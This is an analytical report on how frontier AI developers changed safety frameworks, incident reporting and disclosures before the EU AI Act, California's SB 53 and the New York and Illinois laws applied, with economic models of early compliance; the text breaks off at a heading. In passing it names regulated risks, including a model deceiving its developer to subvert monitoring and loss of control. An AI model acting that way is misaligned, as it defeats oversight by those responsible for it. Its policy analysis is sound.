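# Anticipatory compliance with AI laws: which rule caused which change?

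## Which AI rules were coming, and when did each begin to bind?

Anticipatory compliance means changing a practice to meet a rule before that rule legally binds. The rules here are the European Union's AI Act, with a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet it, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some developers changed how they document and report on safety while legislators were still drafting and amending these texts, which makes it harder to establish how much of a change each rule caused.

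On 19 December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Frontier Compliance Framework. This is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made such a document compulsory from 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans before the law took effect.

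SB 53 very probably explains the timing of Anthropic's framework, but it is harder to tell how much of the conduct described in the framework is due to the law. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and pointed to the voluntary policy on extreme risks that it has had since 2023. It also meant the framework to serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". There were several, including the EU's duties for model developers, which had applied since August, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that the governor signed on the day the framework appeared.

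In a finding at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publishing of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the finding almost word for word. Both laws therefore codify, or write into law, a practice that some companies already followed. The finding rules out the simplest explanation, that frameworks exist because of these laws. However, it is a legislative statement rather than a measurement, and a bill's sponsors have some reason to present the bill as modest.

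Claiming that a law caused a change means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the law. "Without the law" can mean that nobody ever proposed the rule, or that legislators proposed it but it never took effect, say because of a late veto. Suppose a developer rewrote its policy in the summer of 2025 because it expected SB 53 to pass. The rewrite is an effect of the bill if the counterfactual is that nobody proposed it, but not if the counterfactual is a late veto, since the developer would have rewritten the policy anyway. In practice, analysts use an earlier period as a baseline in place of the counterfactual, and to choose that period they need to know when each rule became foreseeable.

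### The dates

The table separates the effective date, when a rule's duties begin to apply, from the enforcement date, when a regulator can start to investigate or fine.

| Rule | First proposal | Final text | Signature | Effective date | Enforcement date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021, without the model rules | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
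| EU Code of Practice | 14 November 2024 (first draft) | 10 July 2025 | Each company signs for itself | August 2025, for signatories | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No separate date |
| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 12 June 2025; amended text 11 March 2026 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No separate date |
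| Illinois SB 315 | 24 January 2025, as a lending bill | 29 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | No separate date |

Several of these cells need qualifying, especially those in the first column. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models; Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and keeps a comparison of the four laws, gives 2 August 2025 as the day from which companies must comply and 2 August 2026 as the day from which the EU's AI Office can enforce. Under Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, so one company can have a new model under the full duties and an older one still in its grace period. The Commission's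 *AI Act* page also describes the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to comply early with the Act's key obligations, during the transition.

In California, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its passage through the Senate to 28 May. An analysis for the California Legislature attributes the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents to later amendments in the Assembly, finalized on 5 September. A California Assembly committee analysis presents SB 53 as the much narrower successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group, and SB 53 sought to implement its June 2025 report. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer preparing for Californian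 regulation in mid-2024 was therefore preparing for stricter rules than those that passed. SB 53 names no general start date, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date also given in the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act has the most complicated history. BillTrack50 (2025) lists a Senate page for it created on 27 March 2025, the best available marker of its introduction. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's vote to 12 June, delivery to the governor to 9 December and the signature to 19 December. By then, Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed with the sponsors on changes that were not yet law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that she signed a second bill containing those changes on 27 March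 2026. It moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the Act became law to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day after the December signature was 19 March, so on a literal reading the first version was in force for eight days.

The amendment changed the RAISE Act's scope, requirements and penalties as well as its date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that passed in June 2025 covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing, barred them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended text replaces the spending test with a revenue test, drops the prohibition, and caps penalties at $1 million and $3 million. Anyone preparing for the law in autumn 2025 was therefore working from the earlier terms.

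Illinois's SB 315 began as a change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Legislators later replaced the entire text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, so the bill number doesn't show when the AI rule appeared. The state Senate passed the new text on 21 May 2026, and the legislature adopted it eight days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 during drafting. In the enacted law, the framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028, while other duties start in 2027.

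### Who has to do what

All three state laws apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. METR notes that the AI Office may exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would ordinarily fall under the European rules but none of the three state laws.

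The main duty under the three American statutes is the framework, which a large developer must write, publish, follow and review at least once a year. The developer must also publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The statutes list the same ten topics, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and risks from a company's internal use of its own models, though New York's requires a description "in detail". The similarity is deliberate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute, so a promise that was once voluntary becomes enforceable. A signatory to the EU's Code also writes a framework, but sends it to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where that is necessary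 to assess or reduce the risk.

Under the state laws, a developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that several companies already issued with new models, counts as this report if it contains the required information. Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a fuller report before the model goes on the EU market, explaining why it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

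On incidents the laws diverge more visibly. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, and there the clock can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three require disclosure within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm:

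- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten for a death
- fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company that adopted a 72-hour procedure during 2026 would go well beyond California's rule, so New York's or Illinois's rule is the more likely reason.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks who report a substantial danger or a breach of the Act, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has nearly identical provisions. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although METR's summary table lists the state's duties as broadly the same as California's. Signatories of the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture,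 and the Code gives non-retaliation as one example of this. The EU's separate Whistleblowing Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

Illinois is the only state that requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to METR's reading of the statute, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

The EU's Code and the American state laws both cover risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state laws also cover serious crimes, such as murder or extortion, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. They count a risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which none of the state laws lists.

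### What signing the Code changes

The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives signatories a ready-made way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models. Meta declined, so under Article 55 it must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that the Act has not influenced a company.

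For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce these duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler saw it first-hand as the founder of a firm that represents model providers before the regulator, but also has a commercial interest in providers taking compliance seriously. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) adds that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own.

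The first formal requests went out on 24 August. According to Mätzler, they show that the AI Office expected providers to have used the year to check whether their models met the Act's criteria, draft the documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or meet its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, received further questions on Article 55.

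In California, by contrast, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and has been able to do so since the duties began. Outsiders can see little of how companies have met the duty to report incidents, because SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The first anonymised official summaries of these reports are due from 1 January 2027.

### Five dates, five meanings of "before"

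Each of these rules has at least five dates, and the one an analyst picks determines which conduct counts as "before the law". For SB 53, the baseline period could end on 31 December 2025, the last day before the duties applied, but it would then include the framework Anthropic published to comply with the law. Ending the baseline when the bill was signed in September avoids that problem but still includes the months when developers could watch the bill advance. Even a baseline ending in January 2025, before the bill existed, includes conduct that could have been influenced by SB 1047 or by the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted.

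The laws also followed different schedules. A safety framework revised in late August 2025, for example, would have come after the EU's effective date, between the New York legislature's vote and the governor's signature, and days before California settled its final text. Illinois's Senate did not pass an AI bill until nine months later. As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so everything developers have done so far came before those laws' effective dates.

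## What did developers change before the rules applied?

The changes that developers themselves linked to a rule mostly came in the last weeks before a legal date, and most were changes to documents. It is much harder to find a practice that a company demonstrably started because a rule was coming. The table grades each dated change by its link to a rule:

- "named" if the developer named the rule
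- "timing" if only the date suggests a connection
- "neither" if the developer gave another reason, or none, and the date points to no rule in particular

| Date | Change | Nearest legal date | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Nine months before the AI Act's signature | Neither |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft framework | Three months after the Code's first draft | Neither |
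| April 2025 | OpenAI updates its Preparedness Framework | Three months before the Code's final text | Neither |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Eight weeks before the Code's final text | Neither |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI say they will sign the Code; Meta refuses | Up to three weeks before the EU's effective date | Named |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI replaces its draft with a full framework | 18 days after the EU's effective date | Timing |
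| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework | 13 days before SB 53's effective date | Named |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI revises its framework | Two days before SB 53's effective date | Named |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy and adds Risk Reports | Eight weeks after SB 53's effective date | Neither |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI rewrites its framework around the Code | 33 days before the EU's enforcement date | Named |
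| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI describes its work on the Code | Two days before the EU's enforcement date | Named |

Strictly speaking, anticipatory compliance covers only what a company did before a rule took effect. xAI's revisions of August 2025 and June 2026 and OpenAI's statement of July 2026 came after the EU's duties had begun to apply, but before the AI Office could enforce them.

### Safety frameworks

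METR (2025) counted twelve developers that had published a safety framework by March 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, whose version was still a draft. The final text of the Code came four months later, and California's bill, SB 53, did not yet require developers to publish a framework. After SB 53 became law, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) still counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Neither rule had yet led another of the companies these researchers followed to publish a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also includes organisations that had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI but had not yet published one. Any early effect of the laws on frameworks would therefore be in revisions to existing ones.

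Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes with a changelog of all nine versions since September 2023, and no entry cites a law as the reason for a change. In October 2024, for example, the company lengthened the cycle for its full assessments from three months to six because, it wrote, the shorter cycle favoured frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

The biggest rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its scaling policy. The company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argued that if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic deliberately keeps legal duties out of this policy and deals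 with them in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework, so tracking the scaling policy alone would miss its response to SB 53.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and updated it in April 2025, while the Code was still being drafted. OpenAI attributed the update to the Seoul pledge and its own commitment to regular review in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, which announced that it would sign the Code. That announcement would have been a natural place to credit the Code if the Code had prompted the update. But companies also like to say they acted before they had to, so the attribution is only moderately good evidence that the Code didn't prompt it. OpenAI has since added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its legal obligations, much as Anthropic did.

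The evidence on Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta is thinner. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later edition of the March count, lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, so the company had revised it, but the reason is unclear. It gives no version number for Microsoft's or Meta's framework. METR's running list shows the latest update for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only a publication date for Microsoft and Meta. The list includes an update by xAI but uses a title that xAI dropped in December 2025, so it probably describes the autumn of that year. If so, neither Microsoft, which had signed the Code, nor Meta, which had refused, had revised its framework by that autumn, after the EU's rules had taken effect.

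xAI changed its framework more than any of the others. The February 2025 draft, in which xAI (2025) promised an update within three months, applied only to future models "not currently in development". Every existing version of its Grok model was therefore exempt. The company missed its deadline of 10 May, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

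The full framework, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, dropped the exemption and set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. The introduction mentions no law. The timing suggests that the EU's rules prompted the changes, since xAI had said on 31 July that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. But xAI was also three months late on its own promise, which could explain the date equally well.

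There is no such doubt about the next version, because xAI (2025) declared on 30 December that it complied with SB 53. The company replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which started at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the statutory one, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also made its "risk owners", the staff who oversee particular risks, responsible for periodic audits and for monitoring critical incidents. Stelling and colleagues had given seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero on internal audit, so this was a substantial addition by the industry's standards, at least on paper. But xAI did not change its two numerical conditions for deployment or its four tests of dangerous capabilities.

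### Who signed the Code, and why

The European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing providers to sign the Code before 1 August, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow it when the AI Act's duties began on 2 August. This request probably explains why the announcements came so close together.

OpenAI said it would sign the Code if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text. It wrote that signing reflected its commitment to "capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans" and reinforced safety measures it had pioneered. In the same announcement, OpenAI launched a programme to sell its services to European governments and mentioned that EU countries were among its top markets. Anthropic gave transparency, safety and accountability as its reasons for signing, and wrote that the frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its own scaling policy.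 Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably do so once it had read the documents. In the same report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its parent company's president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and Code could still slow AI development and deployment there, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Walker objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets.

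xAI announced the next day that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Under the terms set out in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

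Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). On 1 August the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

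The companies named the rule in each of these decisions, but a signature is a promise about later conduct. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced a new safety practice when it said it would sign; both presented the Code as close to what they already did. Companies also had a reason to sign even if they changed nothing. The Commission said it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code, and warned that others might receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories also expected smaller fines.

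### Reports at release

OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it had "long published" system cards with its major releases. Anthropic publishes one with each new family of models. A legal duty to report on a new model at release did not start this practice at either company, though it may have changed what the reports contain.

xAI was a different case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July. The Code's final text was a week old by then, and the Act's duties were about two weeks away. Whatever xAI did later, the approach of the European rules had not changed its practice for that release. Nor can outsiders readily check what changed afterwards, because the Code's full model reports go to the AI Office and a signatory need publish a summary only in some circumstances.

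The clearest new conduct is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced in the February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including whether the benefits justify continuing to train and deploy them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a narrower summary every three months, covering catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Some of the work may overlap, but Anthropic presents the reports as a requirement of its own policy, and they go well beyond what the statute requires.

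### Incidents and whistleblowers

xAI's framework lagged behind the law on incident reporting. In both August and December 2025, the company wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat if it judged this warranted. Two days after the December version, SB 53 began to require reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. In June 2026, xAI (2026) first wrote that it "will provide" the authorities with incident reports by the legal deadline. The company may have followed the statute from January anyway, but California does not make individual reports public, so the wording shows only when the document changed.

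xAI's whistleblower policy changed by a single word. In August, the company wrote that it "will allow" employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. In December, the sentence read "we allow". SB 53 was about to require large developers to have an anonymous channel, so xAI may have opened one during those four months. It may also just have tidied up the sentence. If the channel really was new, this would be among the better examples of the law changing conduct, but the evidence for it is a change of tense.

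Anthropic has three internal channels for safety concerns, one of them anonymous and meant for possible breaches of its scaling policy. Its overview, updated in July 2026, lists them under two voluntary international schemes and does not mention SB 53 there. The scaling policy also commits Anthropic to protection from retaliation and quarterly board updates on reports of non-compliance. Anthropic describes the policy's governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version. That version dates from May 2025, before California's legislature had settled the final text of SB 53, so there is no good reason to credit the law with starting these commitments.

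### Outside testing and model weights

Under the Code, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, according to METR. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with outside testers. OpenAI has a network of external experts who try to break its models' safeguards, and Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR among those that have tested its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and varied external testing. OpenAI may have expanded this work before the EU's enforcement date, but a company can also rank first because its competitors do less.

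About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. Illinois will require a very similar audit from 2028, but that requirement is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's review. The policy's changelog records no such addition after the February 2026 rewrite, and the Illinois Senate did not pass its AI bill until May. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a slightly more likely cause because it would also have required yearly outside audits, though Anthropic does not mention it as a reason.

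xAI's framework became more detailed on the security of model weights at each revision. In August 2025, the company wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. In December it kept this claim and added examples: encrypting the weights, limiting access by role and monitoring for unauthorised transfers in real time. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe such practices, which accounts for the longer text. Since xAI had already claimed the same level of protection in August, the list more likely describes existing controls than new ones.

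Anthropic instead narrowed its main security standard in May 2025, removing sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical risks in question depended on many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safeguards, was more likely to give them that access than theft. Eight weeks later, the Code's final text asked signatories to defend against insider threats. In its statement on signing, Anthropic cited its May revision as an example of the flexibility that good policy needs. The revision did not bring Anthropic closer to meeting the Code, though it may still do so through other documents.

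### Between signing and enforcement

The AI Office wrote that signatories might need time to implement some measures, cybersecurity in particular, and that it would treat those who fell short at first as acting in good faith. Evidence from the first months shows little sudden improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The institute applied its own standards, not the Act's, so a company could have met its legal duties and still received a poor grade.

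xAI shows the delay best, because eleven months passed between its decision to sign and a framework built around the Code. The June 2026 version cites the Code in its footnotes, uses its four categories of risk and adds harmful manipulation, which the American laws do not cover. xAI now commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also promises a written security goal, a term from the Code, that names the attackers its defences must withstand, including insiders and states. SB 53 is no longer mentioned by name.

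By xAI's account, some of this was new. In December 2025, the company relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, because independent tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June it was also training models to resist jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, filtering requests and monitoring use. But xAI had meanwhile concluded that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, which would have been reason enough to strengthen the safeguards even without the Code.

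The same revision made other parts of the framework vaguer. The sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer contain the two numerical conditions for deployment or the names of the tests, and the passage on finding the critical steps in an attack no longer mentions outside experts. xAI may still use all of these internally. A framework can evidently move closer to a rule's structure while giving outsiders less to check. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened in earlier revisions too.

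OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office could enforce the Act, mostly listed safety practices that the company had followed "for years". The most definite new step it described was extending OpenAI's watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, from images to audio. OpenAI tied this to a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. Anthropic was less hurried on the same subject, writing in July 2026 that it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws "by the relevant legal deadlines".

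Signing the Code was also a poor guide to a company's overall standing. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, which had refused, rose from sixth to fourth. These changes don't show that signing had no effect, because the index covers much more than the Code and Meta has to comply with the AI Act either way. Since the Act also applies to non-signatories, they are a poor stand-in for companies not subject to the rules.

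### Withdrawal from the EU, and New York

A company can also respond to a coming rule by not releasing a product where the rule will apply. Google hinted at this in July 2025, when Walker warned that the Act and Code "could chill European model development and deployment", though Google still signed the Code. The warning is weak evidence that Google held anything back, because companies have reason to stress the drawbacks of rules that are still being debated. Better evidence would be a developer launching a model elsewhere but not in the EU, and naming the AI Act as the reason. Even then, researchers would have to rule out data protection and competition law, which can delay the same launch.

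Changes made for New York's RAISE Act are hard to identify, mainly because a company preparing for it would mostly do things it already had to do in California. None of the changes in the table came with an explicit reference to the Act. Anthropic named only California's SB 53 for its Frontier Compliance Framework, and xAI's June 2026 framework does not mention New York.

This silence is weak evidence that nobody prepared. A large developer that complied with SB 53 in January 2026 already had a public framework, reports at release and a procedure for incidents. New York's law adds little to California's, so preparing for it would take small revisions to existing documents, which a company could make without giving a reason. xAI's promise to report incidents "within the required deadlines" would satisfy both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one.

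## Why would a company act before a law binds it?

Some preparations take longer than the time a law gives companies to comply. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about three months before its duties began. That is enough time to write a document, but perhaps not to rebuild the security around model weights or to find outside evaluators and agree on terms with them. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer that starts looking for evaluators only when the rule applies may have to postpone a launch.

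Rushing also costs more, because the company has to pull engineers off other work or hire contractors at short notice. *Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2016), a study of how banks prepared for the Basel III capital rules, lists benefits of moving early that include extra time and the chance to spread out the costs. But a company that moves early may pay for something that no law ever requires.

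### When moving early is cheaper

A small model shows the trade-off. Adopting a practice now costs *c*. Adopting it in a rush after enactment costs *c + r*, and the chance of enactment is *q*. If the bill fails, a firm that waited pays nothing, so waiting costs *q(c + r)* on average. Ignoring any other benefits, the firm moves early if that is more than *c*, which means:

*q > c / (c + r)*

With *c* = 10 and *r* = 5, the threshold is two thirds. If the bill has an even chance of passing, waiting costs 7.5 on average and acting now costs 10, so the firm waits.

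The threshold depends only on the ratio of *r* to *c*. It is one third if rushing triples the cost, and 91% if rushing adds only a tenth. A firm should therefore start early on slow work, such as security, and leave documents until late. Anthropic and xAI did publish their documents late, in the last two weeks before SB 53 took effect. But slow work mostly happens inside a company, so outsiders would see late documents whether or not the company had started that work early.

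Those two documents are also weak evidence of how companies respond to uncertain laws. SB 53 was already law by December 2025, so *q* was close to one and the companies were meeting a deadline. The model is more useful for the months before September, when the bill could still have failed.

Other benefits lower the threshold. Suppose the practice is also worth 6 to the firm, because customers want it or it helps its reputation, and the firm gets this benefit whenever it adopts. The net cost of acting now falls from 10 to 4 and the threshold falls to 44%, so the firm will act on a bill with an even chance of passing. If the practice is worth more than 10, the firm adopts it without any bill.

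### Two bills with the same requirement

Suppose two pending bills require the same practice, and each has an independent 50% chance of passing. Neither reaches the two-thirds threshold alone, but the chance that both fail is 25%, so there is a 75% chance that at least one passes. Waiting would then cost 11.25 on average, so the firm acts early. It is hard to divide the credit between the bills, because neither would have been enough by itself.

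The result changes if the bills' chances are linked. In the table, each bill still has a 50% chance taken alone.

| How the bills are linked | Chance that at least one passes | Average cost of waiting | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass or both fail | 50% | 7.5 | Wait |
| If one passes, the other has a 70% chance | 65% | 9.75 | Wait |
| Independent | 75% | 11.25 | Move early |
| Exactly one passes | 100% | 15 | Move early |

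With these costs, the firm acts early only if the passage of one bill would leave the other with less than a two-thirds chance of passing. The more likely the bills are to pass or fail together, the less the second bill adds to the firm's reason to act early.

The American bills were probably linked in this way. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting its governor's decision at the time. New York and Illinois then both enacted laws closely resembling California's. A developer in mid-2025 would have been wrong to treat the California and New York bills' chances of becoming law as independent.

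The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so a company that sold its models there already faced a near-certain duty to assess and reduce severe risks. The state bills added little to *q* for that work. They mattered more for duties that the EU did not impose, such as publishing the full safety framework.

### Heading off a stricter law

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm can't influence whether the bill passes, but economists who study pollution rules often assume it can. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers have to spend time and money to organise politically. If firms restrain themselves enough, consumers gain too little from a new law to make the campaign worthwhile. The paper predicts that firms voluntarily restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater, and its data on toxic chemical releases supported this.

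*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a single firm bargaining over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, there is some probability of legislation. A voluntary agreement can save both sides money because it is more flexible and cheaper to administer, so in this model there is always a deal that benefits both. The more likely legislation is, the larger the cut the firm will generally accept. With several firms, an agreement becomes less likely because each can hope that the others will cut enough to prevent legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some firms in an industry would still have reason to take part.

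Lyon and Maxwell (2004) show in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that a law that is more likely to pass does not necessarily bring more early action. In their model, an industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily. A campaign group then decides whether to pay for a political push, and if it does, the proposed law passes with a fixed probability. The industry's costs rise with the square of its effort, so the last steps towards full compliance are the most expensive.

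Suppose the campaign costs a tenth of what the group would gain from the law. Their formulas then give these results, with effort as a share of what the law would require and costs as a share of the cost of full compliance:

| Chance that the law passes | Effort needed to prevent the campaign | Cost of that effort | Average cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | Act |
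| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 90% | Act |

When a law is unlikely to pass, the industry can discourage campaigners with a small voluntary step. When the law is very likely to pass, the industry will probably have to do the work anyway, and it saves a little by voluntarily doing slightly less than the law would require. In between, preventing the campaign is expensive and the law may well fail, so the industry waits to see whether it passes. A company's inaction while a bill had an even chance of passing is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a stronger threat, or even a weaker one.

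These models only partly fit frontier AI. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, but the law passed anyway. The frameworks may have helped prevent a stricter law, since SB 53 is much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047, but lobbying or the governor's own views could equally be the reason.

*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) is closer to the AI case because it models disclosure rules, and disclosure is most of what the state laws require. In the model, firms disclose more when they face the threat of stricter rules, but mostly just enough to prevent them. In many cases, they can prevent the rules only if some firms disclose more than others.

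The threat of a law can also change conduct even if the law is never passed. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) analyses a regulator who promises not to tax farmers as long as they meet a water-quality target. The farmers can meet the target and never pay the tax, but if the threat lapses and their measures are easy to undo, they stop. A safety framework is easier to undo than most farm improvements, so a pledge that companies made to head off a law may not last once the law is no longer a threat.

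### Setting the standard and keeping on good terms with the regulator

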